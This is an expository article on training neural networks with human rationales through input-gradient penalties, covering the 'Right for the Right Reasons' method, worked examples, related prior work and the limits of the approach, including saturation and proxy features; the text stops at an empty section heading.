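# Training neural networks with human rationales by penalising their explanations

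## Labels, human rationales and model explanations

Explanation regularisation is a method of training neural networks in which a person gives the correct label for a training example and marks the parts of the input that justify it. Ordinary supervised training uses only the label. This method also adds a term to the quantity that training minimises, and the term grows when an estimate of what the network relied on disagrees with what the person marked. Researchers have applied the method to text, images and tables of measurements.

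Most of this work concerns classifiers, which are functions that take an input, such as a patient's record or a film review, and return a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. A classifier's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The training loss measures how badly its outputs fit the labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss. Because the loss depends only on the outputs and the labels, two classifiers that give the same probabilities on the training data have the same loss, even if they use different features of the input.

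### The asthma rule

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) motivates its method with a medical case. Pneumonia is more dangerous for people with asthma, but a model intended to prioritise care for pneumonia patients had learned from hospital data that asthma was a sign of low risk. The asthmatic patients in the data had done well because they had received better care.

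The case comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Ross and colleagues describe a model of hospital readmission, but the asthma problem arose in a mid-1990s project that predicted the probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The labels were therefore accurate, but a model that fitted them well would have recommended treating patients with asthma at home, without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

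The other difference is that Caruana and colleagues report the pattern for a rule-based system and for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature, but only presumed that the neural networks had learned it too. The networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor). The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression, because a doctor could read the weight on asthma and correct it. They could easily have removed asthma from the networks' inputs, but they worried that they had no way to find other rules of this kind. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

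Asthma is a spurious feature here, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Testing on held-out records from the same hospitals would not expose it, because asthmatic patients survive more often in those records too. Exposing it requires out-of-domain data, which comes from a different source or distribution than the training data. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) uses a dataset that allows both kinds of test. The task is to decide whether a sentence contains an argument on a topic such as the minimum wage. In one version the training and test sentences cover the same topics, and in the other the test topics are new, so memorising the vocabulary of particular debates does not help the classifier.

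Text datasets often contain spurious features their makers never intended. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding by Gururangan and colleagues that, on the best-known dataset for this task, a model that sees only the hypothesis still picks the right label out of three 67% of the time. For instance, "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions, so the model can use these words to guess the label without the premise.

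### Two kinds of gradient

A gradient measures how much a network's output changes after a small change to either its parameters or its input. For *f*(*x*) = *wx* with *w* = 3 and *x* = 2, the derivative with respect to the parameter *w* is 2, and the derivative with respect to the input *x* is 3.

Ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters. It holds the data fixed, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The input gradient holds the weights fixed and has one entry for each input feature, describing how the output would respond if that feature of the patient or the review were slightly different. In logistic regression, the input gradient of the score (the log-odds) is the list of weights, which is the same for every patient. The negative number that the doctors could read off for asthma was one of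 its entries. A neural network has no single weight for asthma, but it has an input gradient for each patient, which may differ from one patient to the next and takes little computation. Ross and colleagues build their method on this gradient by adding a penalty where it is large on features that a person marked as irrelevant.

### What people supply

A human rationale is a person's stated justification for a label. One of its two main forms, the highlight rationale, marks parts of the input. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) gives an example from the inference task. The premise describes a blond child kneeling on a couch, and the hypothesis describes the same child as having brown hair. The label is contradiction, and the annotator has marked the words "blond" and "brown". A computer represents this highlight as a list of ones and zeros,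 with one entry per word.

A free-text rationale consists of sentences and may include facts that the input does not contain. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, give an example in which the premise has a race dog running on a track and the hypothesis has the dog running around his yard. The annotator wrote, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Highlighting words in the two sentences could not express this, because neither sentence contains that fact. But highlights line up with the input word by word or pixel by pixel, so a training procedure can compare them directly with numbers it extracts from the network.

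Terminology varies a good deal. In *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call the two forms of rationale extractive and abstractive, and note that others have used "annotator rationale" even for machine-produced highlights.

There is some evidence that rationales carry information that labels lack. Camburu and colleagues collected free-text explanations for the whole inference dataset, then trained a network to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone. About 7 of its first 100 explanations on the test set were correct. The same kind of network, trained to predict the label from the hypothesis, was right on 66 of those 100 examples. This suggests that the give-away words that let a network predict most labels rarely let it write a correct explanation.

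### Annotator rationales before neural networks

Training on highlights predates the current generation of neural networks. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One author went through 1,800 of them and highlighted the passages that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, about eight or nine per review.

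Their classifier, a linear support vector machine (SVM), represents a review as a vector **x** that records which of 17,744 words and punctuation marks occur in it. It computes the score **w** · **x**, where **w** holds one weight for each word or punctuation mark, and classifies the review as positive if the score is positive. The label *y* is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Ordinary SVM training chooses weights to make *y*(**w** · **x**) at least 1 for each training review, and penalises every review that falls short.

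To use the highlights, Zaidan and colleagues made contrast examples. They deleted one highlighted passage from a review, which gave a new vector **v**, and required the classifier to be less confident about the shortened review than about the original:

*y*(**w** · **x** − **w** · **v**) ≥ *μ*(1 − *ξ*)

Here *μ* sets how large the drop in confidence should be, and *ξ* is an allowance, again penalised, for cases where the constraint cannot hold. The vectors **x** and **v** differ only in the words that the deletion removed from the review altogether. Suppose the annotator highlighted "the romance was enchanting", and "the" and "was" also occur elsewhere in the review. The constraint then requires the weights of "romance" and "enchanting" to add up to a sufficiently large positive number (after a rescaling for the length of the review). The classifier can still use other words as well. Dividing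 both sides by *μ* gives an ordinary SVM constraint on the artificial example (**x** − **v**)/*μ*, so standard software could train the classifier.

With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Highlighting only half of the training reviews gave 91.7%, nearly all of the gain. However, an SVM trained only on the highlighted passages did worse than one trained on the reviews with those passages removed. The gain was also measured with highlights from a single annotator, who was one of the researchers.

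In a separate timing study, three of four annotators took roughly twice as long to label and mark rationales as to label alone, and the fourth took more than four times as long. Herrewijnen and colleagues found several later studies of similar tasks in which the time at most doubled.

The number of passages that annotators marked varied more, from about 5 per review to about 11. The guidelines did not require them to mark everything, so an unmarked sentence may still be good evidence. This is a problem for any method that treats unmarked text as irrelevant. The contrast constraint avoids it by applying only to marked passages. A penalty on irrelevant features avoids it only if annotators have deliberately marked which parts are irrelevant.

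Deletion does not always remove evidence cleanly. Zaidan and colleagues mention an annotator who highlights the crossing lines in an image of an 8, which distinguish it from a 0. Turning those pixels white or black creates new shapes, and the classifier may respond to them. Computing an input gradient does not require editing the image.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A human rationale records what a person thinks should matter to a classifier's decision. Comparing it with the classifier requires an estimate of what did matter. An attribution provides this by giving each part of the input a score that estimates how much it influenced a given output. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan application, where an attribution shows the relative importance of the applicant's job, salary and age for the decision.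 The input gradient is one way to compute such scores. Other methods alter the input and observe how the output changes.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Earlier work had often conflated the two. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would reliably indicate a correct answer, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement of an explanation can measure only its plausibility. They also consider perfect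 faithfulness unattainable and argue for measuring faithfulness by degrees.

Agreement with human highlights is also a measure of plausibility. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER* that a close match does not establish that the model relied on the matching words. Their benchmark therefore tests faithfulness separately. One test, comprehensiveness, reuses the contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues. It deletes the words that an explanation picks out and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive and this drops to 0.55 without those words, the comprehensiveness score is 0.40. A second test, sufficiency, keeps only the words that the explanation picks out and compares the resulting probability with the original one. Both tests are imperfect, because a review with missing words is unlike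 anything in the training data and the classifier may respond to the deletions themselves.

Human highlights may score poorly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so Carton and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), see a contradiction in using them as the gold standard for machine explanations. Explanation regularisation trains a network's attributions to match human highlights, which makes them more plausible by construction. Whether the network also stops using the spurious feature depends on how faithful the attributions are throughout training.

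### Rationales that a model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The program then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. When a model writes reasons before its answer, it first generates the rationale tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, each conditional on the question *q* and the rationale tokens before it. It then generates the answer *a* with probability *P*(*a* | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ). This rationale, also known as a chain of thought, is an output of the model that becomes part of the input for its answer.

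Camburu and colleagues built an early related system from two networks. One wrote an explanation from the premise and hypothesis, and the other predicted the label from that explanation alone, so the label had to depend on the explanation. A language model that writes a chain of thought can still read the question when it answers, so its answer may depend on the rationale, on the question directly, or on both. A generated rationale can therefore be plausible without being faithful, a risk that *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) also raises.

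## The input-gradient penalty step by step

Ross and colleagues record a person's judgement in an annotation mask *A*, a table of zeros and ones with one row per training example and one column per input feature. The entry *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if feature *j* should not matter for example *n*, and 0 otherwise. The ones therefore mark the opposite of an ordinary highlight rationale, in which they mark the evidence. Training minimises this loss:

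*L* = Σₙ Σₖ −*y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + *λ*₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( *A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ )² + *λ*₂ Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ²

The sums run over the training examples *n*, the input features *j*, the classes *k* and the network's parameters *θ*ᵢ.

The first term is the cross-entropy, where *ŷ*ₙₖ is the network's predicted probability that example *n* belongs to class *k*, and *y*ₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The last term is weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the parameters that keeps them small.

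The middle term is the explanation loss. To compute it for one example, we add up the logarithms of the class probabilities and differentiate the sum with respect to each input feature. Multiplying by the mask removes the derivatives for features that the person left unmarked. We then square the remaining derivatives and add them up. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much the explanation loss and the weight decay count relative to the cross-entropy.

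A row of zeros adds nothing to the explanation loss, so annotators can mark some examples and skip the rest. Because each example has its own row, a feature can be marked irrelevant in one example but not in another. For example, a corner pixel might be part of a watermark in one photograph and part of the animal in the next.

Ross and colleagues keep the marked features in the data, although deleting them would be simpler, because people may mark features imprecisely. The penalty reduces the model's reliance on marked features, but a marked feature can still influence the output if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than it adds to the penalty.

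Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because the gradient of a relevant feature often ought to be small. If a classifier is already almost certain that a review is positive, one more favourable word should barely change the probability. Nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, either, whereas the target for an irrelevant feature is zero. The explanation loss therefore only penalises gradients on the features marked irrelevant, and the network has to lower its cross-entropy using the others.

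### A two-feature example

A logistic regression with two features has the logit, or log-odds of class 1, *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its probability for class 1 is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). One training example has *x* = (1, 1) and belongs to class 1. The weights (1, 2) and (3, 0) both give a logit of 3, a probability of 0.953 and a cross-entropy of 0.049. Feature 2 contributes two thirds of the logit with the first weights and none of it with the second.

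Suppose a person has marked feature 2 as irrelevant. The derivative of log *p* with respect to the logit is 1 − *p*, and the derivative of log(1 − *p*) is −*p*, so the derivative of their sum is 1 − 2*p*. The logit changes by *w*₂ for each unit of feature 2, so the input gradient on that feature is (1 − 2*p*)*w*₂. For the weights (1, 2), this is −0.905 × 2 = −1.81. Squaring it and multiplying by *λ*₁ gives a penalty of about 3.28*λ*₁, compared with 0 for the weights (3, 0).

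Weight decay ranks the two classifiers in the opposite order. The squared weights add up to 5 for (1, 2) and 9 for (3, 0), so weight decay alone moves the classifier towards spreading its weight over both features. A gradient penalty without a mask also favours (1, 2), at 4.10*λ*₁ compared with 7.37*λ*₁ for (3, 0). Adding the mask makes the penalty lower for (3, 0) instead.

The factor 1 − 2*p* is zero at *p* = 0.5, so an example exactly on the boundary between the two classes adds nothing to the explanation loss, however large *w*₂ is. Gradients of other outputs behave differently. The table compares them for the weights (1, 2) at two inputs of class 1: the original one and *x* = (2, −1), where the logit is 0.

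| Output differentiated | Input gradient | Squared gradient on feature 2 at *p* = 0.953 | Squared gradient on feature 2 at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 | *p*(1 − *p*)*w* | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Log probability of class 1 | (1 − *p*)*w* | 0.009 | 1 |
| Summed log probabilities | (1 − 2*p*)*w* | 3.28 | 0 |
| Logit | *w* | 4 | 4 |

The probability changes fastest near the boundary and levels off where the classifier is confident, so a penalty on the probability's gradient would be very small at (1, 1), even though the classifier relies on feature 2 there. This matters because a network that has learned a spurious feature is likely to be confident on most of its training data. The gradient of the summed log probabilities is smallest near the boundary and largest where the classifier is confident, and the gradient of the logit is the same everywhere.

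Ross and colleagues report that penalising the input gradients of log probabilities worked best. Summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class, perhaps because the predicted class switches abruptly at the decision boundary.

With more classes, the zero at the boundary is less of a problem. For ten classes, the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to the logit of class *k* is 1 − 10*p*ₖ, so the derivatives are all zero only when every class has a probability of 0.1. The penalty would generally still be nonzero for an image to which a network gives equal probabilities of being a 3 or a 7.

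### Differentiating twice

Training needs the derivative of the explanation loss with respect to each weight, but that loss already contains a derivative with respect to the input. One training step therefore goes as follows:

1. A forward pass computes the class probabilities for a batch of examples.
2. A backward pass computes the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to each input feature.
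3. The program applies the mask, squares the result, multiplies it by *λ*₁, and adds the cross-entropy and the weight decay.
4. A second backward pass differentiates this total with respect to every weight, working back through the calculations of both earlier passes.
5. The optimiser adjusts the weights.

In the logistic example, the explanation loss is *λ*₁(1 − 2*p*)²*w*₂². With *λ*₁ = 1 and weights (1, 2), its derivative with respect to *w*₂ is 3.93. The factor *w*₂² contributes 3.28 of this. The other 0.65 arises because lowering *w*₂ also makes the classifier less confident, which brings 1 − 2*p* closer to zero. Lowering *w*₁ reduces confidence in the same way, so the derivative with respect to *w*₁ is also 0.65. The cross-entropy slightly favours larger weights, with a derivative of −0.047 for each.

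If the optimiser moves each weight by a tenth of its total derivative, the weights go from (1, 2) to about (0.94, 1.61). The spurious feature loses weight about six times as fast as the legitimate one. The downward pull on *w*₁ is proportional to *w*₂², so it weakens as *w*₂ shrinks, and the cross-entropy then raises *w*₁ again.

The second backward pass requires the software to keep a record of the first, which it would normally discard. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes the same requirement for a different gradient penalty, used to train image generators. That penalty pushes the length of the input gradient towards 1, whereas the explanation loss pushes the marked entries towards 0.

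Differentiating twice takes a fixed multiple of the time needed for an ordinary forward and backward pass, however many inputs or weights the network has. Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, worked out the passes by hand for a general class of penalties on input derivatives. After an ordinary forward and backward pass, their algorithm makes one more of each to track how fast every quantity in the network changes as the input moves in a chosen direction. Each extra pass takes nearly as long as its ordinary counterpart.

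They also trained a network with ten hidden units only on the derivative of an unknown function. The network matched the derivative very accurately but the function itself poorly. In explanation regularisation, the cross-entropy term supplies the missing information about the correct outputs.

Penalising the gradient of each class separately multiplies the computation time by the number of classes, as Etmann (2019) points out in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*. Ross and colleagues avoid this by adding the log probabilities before differentiating, so they need only one input gradient per example.

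The networks in the 2017 experiments used ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. A small change in the weights can switch such a unit on or off, which makes the input gradient jump. Etmann also examined these jumps and concluded that they are not a big problem in practice, because training on batches of examples can reduce the instability.

### Double backpropagation

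Penalties on input gradients were already about 25 years old in 2017. *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1991) presented a training algorithm called double backpropagation. It was meant to improve accuracy on new data by keeping small changes to the image of a character from changing the network's output. The algorithm minimises ℓ + *λ*‖∇ₓℓ‖², where ℓ is the ordinary loss on an example and ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. It uses no mask, so it treats all input features alike.

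A longer study by Drucker and Le Cun (1992), *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, reported significant improvements with several architectures and test sets, especially for those architectures that had already performed very well. The method also produced smaller weights.

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018), a master's thesis that extends the 2017 work, shows that the explanation loss becomes double backpropagation when the mask is all ones and only the log probability of the correct class is kept, except that Drucker and Le Cun used squared error where Ross uses cross-entropy. Replacing the summed log probabilities with the log probability of the correct class matters at the boundary, where only the latter still has a gradient (see the last column of the table above).

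*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) shows that in linear regression, a gradient penalty without a mask is equivalent to stronger weight decay (a ridge penalty). Flake and Pearlmutter explain that the two differ in neural networks because large weights in a nonlinear model do not always produce large derivatives. With a mask, they differ even in a linear model, because the gradient penalty shrinks only the weights of marked features.

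Ross also tested the penalty without a mask as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In a pilot study, 11 people looked at handwritten digits that an attack had altered until the network classified them as a different digit. People agreed with the new classification in 2.0% of cases when the target was an ordinary network, and in 16.4% when it was a network trained with the penalty. The study was small, but it suggests that fooling the second network more often required changes that a person would also recognise as a different digit.

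### The experiments of 2017

Ross and colleagues tested their loss on networks that were small even for the time, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. For most experiments they set *λ*₁ to 1000. They built the three datasets on which they tested masks, so they knew exactly which features to mark.

The first dataset contains 5 × 5-pixel images in four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels all have the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither is true. A network can therefore classify every image correctly with either rule. Without a mask, it learned the corner rule each time training restarted from new random weights. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule.

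This took annotations on roughly 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. When the researchers made sure that every batch contained some annotated images, 50 in total were enough, or 0.2%. At that rate, a random batch of 256 images would contain half an annotated image on average, so many training steps would have had no explanation loss.

The switch between the two rules was gradual, with the network using a mixture of them over a wide range of penalty strengths and numbers of annotated images. A penalty that is too weak or covers too few examples may therefore reduce the network's use of a spurious feature without ending it.

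On the same images, a mask could reduce the amount of training data needed. When the mask covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. A mask covering only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can have different colours in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2), while four corners can match in only 4.

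Each of the 100 examples in the second dataset, Iris-Cancer, combines four measurements of an iris flower with 30 features from a breast cancer dataset, paired so that the species of the flower always corresponds to the diagnosis. Across 350 random splits into training and test data, the network averaged 92% accuracy on the test examples. Accuracy fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the network had depended on them. When the network was trained with these four features marked, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

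Decoy MNIST, the third dataset, is a variant of a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers added a 4 × 4 pixel grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the brightness of the square was 255 − 25*y*, where *y* is the digit, so a 0 had a white square and a 9 had a nearly black one. In the test images, the brightness was random.

| Training data and method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
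|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 98% | 96% |
| Digits with decoy squares, no mask | 99.6% | 55% |
| Digits with decoy squares, squares marked as irrelevant | not stated | about the same as for the original digits |

Even the misled network did much better than the 10% expected from guessing. Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to the decoy rule not being especially simple and the digits not being especially hard to recognise.

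The Iris-Cancer and Decoy MNIST results are good evidence that the penalty changed what the networks relied on, because the test data broke the link between the spurious feature and the label. However, the conditions were ideal, since the masks covered exactly the spurious features and none came from annotators explaining their own decisions.

Ross and colleagues also compared input gradients with LIME, an attribution method that alters an input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. For this they used a fourth dataset, newsgroup posts about atheism or Christianity, which their network classified with 94% accuracy. The gradients identified all the words that LIME did, with similar weights. Some of these words were sensible, such as "church" for Christianity, but others, such as "edu" for atheism, were not.

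Speed was the more important difference for training. On Decoy MNIST, LIME took 1.54 seconds to produce one explanation, while computing the input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. At those rates, explaining 10,000 images once takes more than four hours with LIME and about half a second with gradients, and training has to repeat the calculation many times.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

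Practitioners usually choose a constant such as *λ*₁ by training with several values and keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy on a validation set, which is data held back from training. This does not work when the validation set contains the same spurious feature as the training set. In Decoy MNIST, the squares in the validation images would still reveal the digit, so this method would probably select *λ*₁ = 0, which gave 55% accuracy on the test set.

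Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*₁ until the explanation loss is about as large as the cross-entropy early in training. In their tests, values in this range also gave the highest test accuracy, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. The rule's main advantage is that it requires no data free of the spurious feature. However, Ross and colleagues needed such data to confirm the rule, and they confirmed it on small constructed problems.

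The logistic example suggests one reason why *λ*₁ had to be as high as 1000. An untrained classifier assigns similar probabilities to all classes, which makes the gradient of the summed log probabilities very small. With two classes and *p* = 0.51, the factor (1 − 2*p*)² is 0.0004, compared with 0.82 at *p* = 0.953.

If *λ*₁ is much too high, the cross-entropy becomes negligible next to the penalty, and the network does no better than random guessing. A network that gives the same output for every input has an input gradient of zero, so its penalty is zero whatever the mask. In the logistic example, the weights (0, 0) have a penalty of zero and a cross-entropy of 0.69.

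Ross describes a less obvious failure in a problem with two input features and no mask. When the penalty far outweighed the cross-entropy, training moved towards functions that were flat only in certain regions, usually near the edges of the training data. A penalty on second derivatives gave more sensible results, but calculating it exactly multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of input features.

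### Finding other explanations without annotations

A mask requires someone who knows which features are irrelevant. For cases where nobody does, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called find-another-explanation, which generates the masks from the networks themselves:

1. Train a network without a mask.
2. Compute its input gradient on every training example, and mark each feature whose gradient is at least a fraction *c* of the largest one.
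3. Train a new network with these features marked as irrelevant.
4. Add the features on which the new network depends most to the mask, and repeat.

With *c* = 0.67, a common choice in the experiments, step 2 usually marked between 2% and 5% of the entries. The researchers stop when accuracy drops or the gradients no longer change. This produces a series of networks that may be similarly accurate but rely on different features. An expert then inspects them and chooses one, which means judging a handful of finished networks instead of thousands of training examples. Experts can also prioritise the examples on which the networks disagree.

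On the colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected with only two rules to learn. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy, although no one had marked those measurements as irrelevant.

On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition was enough to recover the accuracy of a network trained on the original digits. Some networks from the last repetition went back to using the grey squares, so later networks in the series are not necessarily better. Results were less clear on the newsgroup posts, where the most important words changed from one network to the next and training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

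Ross and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the procedure has covered the space of possible models once the gradients stop changing. Ross weakened this to "may have" in the thesis and gave a counterexample. In it, two features are both positive in one class and both negative in the other, so either feature is enough to separate the classes. A network trained on these data tends to draw a diagonal boundary that uses both, so step 2 marks both features everywhere. The next network is then penalised equally for using either feature, and the procedure never finds the two classifiers that each use a single feature.

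Ross's solution is to train the networks at the same time and penalise them for having similar input gradients. For two networks with gradients **g**₁ and **g**₂ on an example, the added term is

(**g**₁ · **g**₂)² / (‖**g**₁‖² ‖**g**₂‖² + *ε*)

where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, as with two identical diagonal boundaries, and 0 when they are at right angles. Trained in this way on the counterexample, one network learned a horizontal boundary and the other a vertical one.

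## Why the penalty changes what a classifier relies on, and where the argument stops

Labels rarely determine which rule a network learns. Ross retells a story about a father who stands on a motorway bridge with his son and calls out whenever a sports car passes. All the sports cars are red, so after ten minutes the boy is sure he has understood and calls out at an old red Volkswagen Beetle. Networks trained on the same data can likewise learn different rules. Tao and Shokri (2025) point out in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that repeated runs of one training algorithm can produce networks with similar accuracy that often disagree about individual inputs.

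When two networks fit the labels equally well, as in the earlier two-feature example, the explanation loss favours the one with smaller gradients on the masked features. This works only if the unmasked features can also predict the labels. Otherwise, the penalty can only worsen the network's fit to the labels.

Calculus connects the gradient to the network's behaviour. Let *f*(*s*) be the logit after one masked feature has increased by *s* while everything else stays the same. Then

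*f*(*d*) − *f*(0) = ∫₀ᵈ *f*′(*s*) d*s*

If the derivative is zero all the way from 0 to *d*, changing the feature within that range does not change the logit. The same holds when several masked features change together along a straight line.

This argument is easy to turn into a loss for classification. The input exists before the network runs, so a person can mark it once and the mask stays valid throughout training. The output is a handful of class probabilities, which a program can reduce to one number and differentiate once per example. The mask and the gradient also each have one entry per input feature, unlike a free-text rationale.

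### Between the training points

The argument needs a zero derivative along the whole path, but the explanation loss measures the derivative only at the training inputs. Suppose its value there is *g*, and *L* is the most it can change per unit of distance. At distance *s* its size is then at most |*g*| + *Ls*, and integrating from 0 to *d* gives

|*f*(*d*) − *f*(0)| ≤ |*g*|*d* + *Ld*²/2

If *g* = 0.01 and *L* = 8 for a pixel whose value runs from 0 to 1, brightening it by a hundredth of its range changes the logit by at most 0.0005. Moving it across the full range can change the logit by 4.01, enough to raise a probability from 0.12 to 0.88. The gradient contributes 0.01 of this change, and the other 4 comes from the term that the explanation loss leaves out.

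In text, large changes are the normal case. A word is either present or absent, so removing it moves a feature from 1 to 0. (Networks that represent each word as a list of numbers jump from one list to another when a word is swapped.) The bound is only an upper limit, but a network with two ReLU units shows that such a change can occur. Let *t* be 1 if a masked word occurs in the text and 0 if it does not:

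*f*(*t*) = −2 + 4 ReLU(2*t* − 0.5) − 4 ReLU(2*t* − 1.5)

The logit is flat near *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, and rises steeply between 0.25 and 0.75. The explanation loss is therefore zero on every real text, where *t* is either 0 or 1, even though the word alone moves the logit from −2 to 2. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps between values, so there is no finite *L* and the bound does not limit the word's effect.

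Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, analyse networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Even when every masked derivative is zero at every training input, the output can still change as units switch on or off between those inputs. The possible change grows with the distance moved and with the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay keeps that sum small, which helps explain why the gradient penalty works better with weight decay. In the network above, the squared weights sum to 40, excluding the constants. The function 2 ReLU(2*t*) rises by the same amount in a straight line, and its squared weights sum to only 8. Its gradient is nonzero at *t* = 1, so the explanation loss can penalise it there.

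They also trained a small network on points in a plane, with the vertical coordinate masked. A network that ignored this coordinate would have vertical decision boundaries. Without weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened it.

Their theoretical account of this uses Gaussian process regression, which starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it on the data. Here the data include a slope of zero in the irrelevant feature at each training point. How smooth the functions are depends on a length scale, roughly the distance over which their values stay similar. According to the theorem, moving the irrelevant feature by *δ* changes the output by an amount proportional to *δ* and to the expected value of 1/length². Keeping this change small requires a long length scale, which also stops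 the function from varying quickly in the relevant feature. A Gaussian process could have a separate length scale for each feature, but neural networks have no corresponding setting. The derivation uses approximations that hold only when *δ* is small compared with the distance to the training points, so the theorem is better read as a description of how the error scales than as an exact limit.

### Saturation

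A derivative can also be zero because a feature has already had its full effect. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can vanish far from the decision boundary, where they give little information about which features matter. Using log probabilities avoids the flattening caused by converting logits into probabilities, but hidden units can still flatten the logit itself.

Suppose a film review classifier computes the score min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), where *x*₁ is 1 if the review contains the word "enchanting", *x*₂ is 1 if it names a studio whose films happen to have good reviews in the training data, and each is otherwise 0. When a review contains both, the score is capped at 1, and removing either word doesn't change it. Both derivatives are zero, so marking the studio's name as irrelevant adds no penalty. But the classifier still relies on the name, because a review that contains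 only the studio's name also scores 1.

The derivative is not zero for reviews that contain neither word, so a mask on those reviews would expose the problem. But annotators can mark only the words that occur in a text, so someone would have to extend the mask to reviews in which the word is absent.

### Proxies outside the mask

A partial derivative measures how the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. A network can therefore be completely insensitive to a masked feature and still use the same information from other features.

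In a version of the pneumonia case with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and 5% of them die, compared with 12% of the others. The records also list inhaler prescriptions, which 90 of the asthmatic patients and 45 of the others have. If a doctor masks asthma but not inhalers, a network can learn that patients with an inhaler have a 7.3% risk of death and patients without one have an 11.9% risk. This lowers the cross-entropy and adds nothing to the explanation loss. The network now relies instead on a proxy, an unmasked feature that carries much of the same information, and would still underestimate the danger to patients with asthma.

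The find-another-explanation procedure relies on the same effect. It penalises the features that one network used so that the next network will use others, but nothing in the loss ensures that the new features are legitimate.

Heo and colleagues found a possible proxy in a set of skin images that a classifier must sort into cancerous and non-cancerous. About half of the non-cancerous images contain a colourful patch, and none of the cancerous ones do. The masks cover the patch, but the images with patches also tend to show the skin at a smaller scale. The researchers suggest that the smaller scale may make these images easy to classify even for a network that ignores the patch.

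Tao and Shokri see this as a reason to teach networks the right features directly, because stating the right reason is easier than listing every wrong one. They also argue that removing a known spurious feature from the data is simpler than penalising it, although removal, like the penalty, would leave the inhaler in place. Masking everything outside a highlighted passage would rule out more proxies, but it would also penalise any good evidence the annotator left unmarked.

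### Perturbing the masked features

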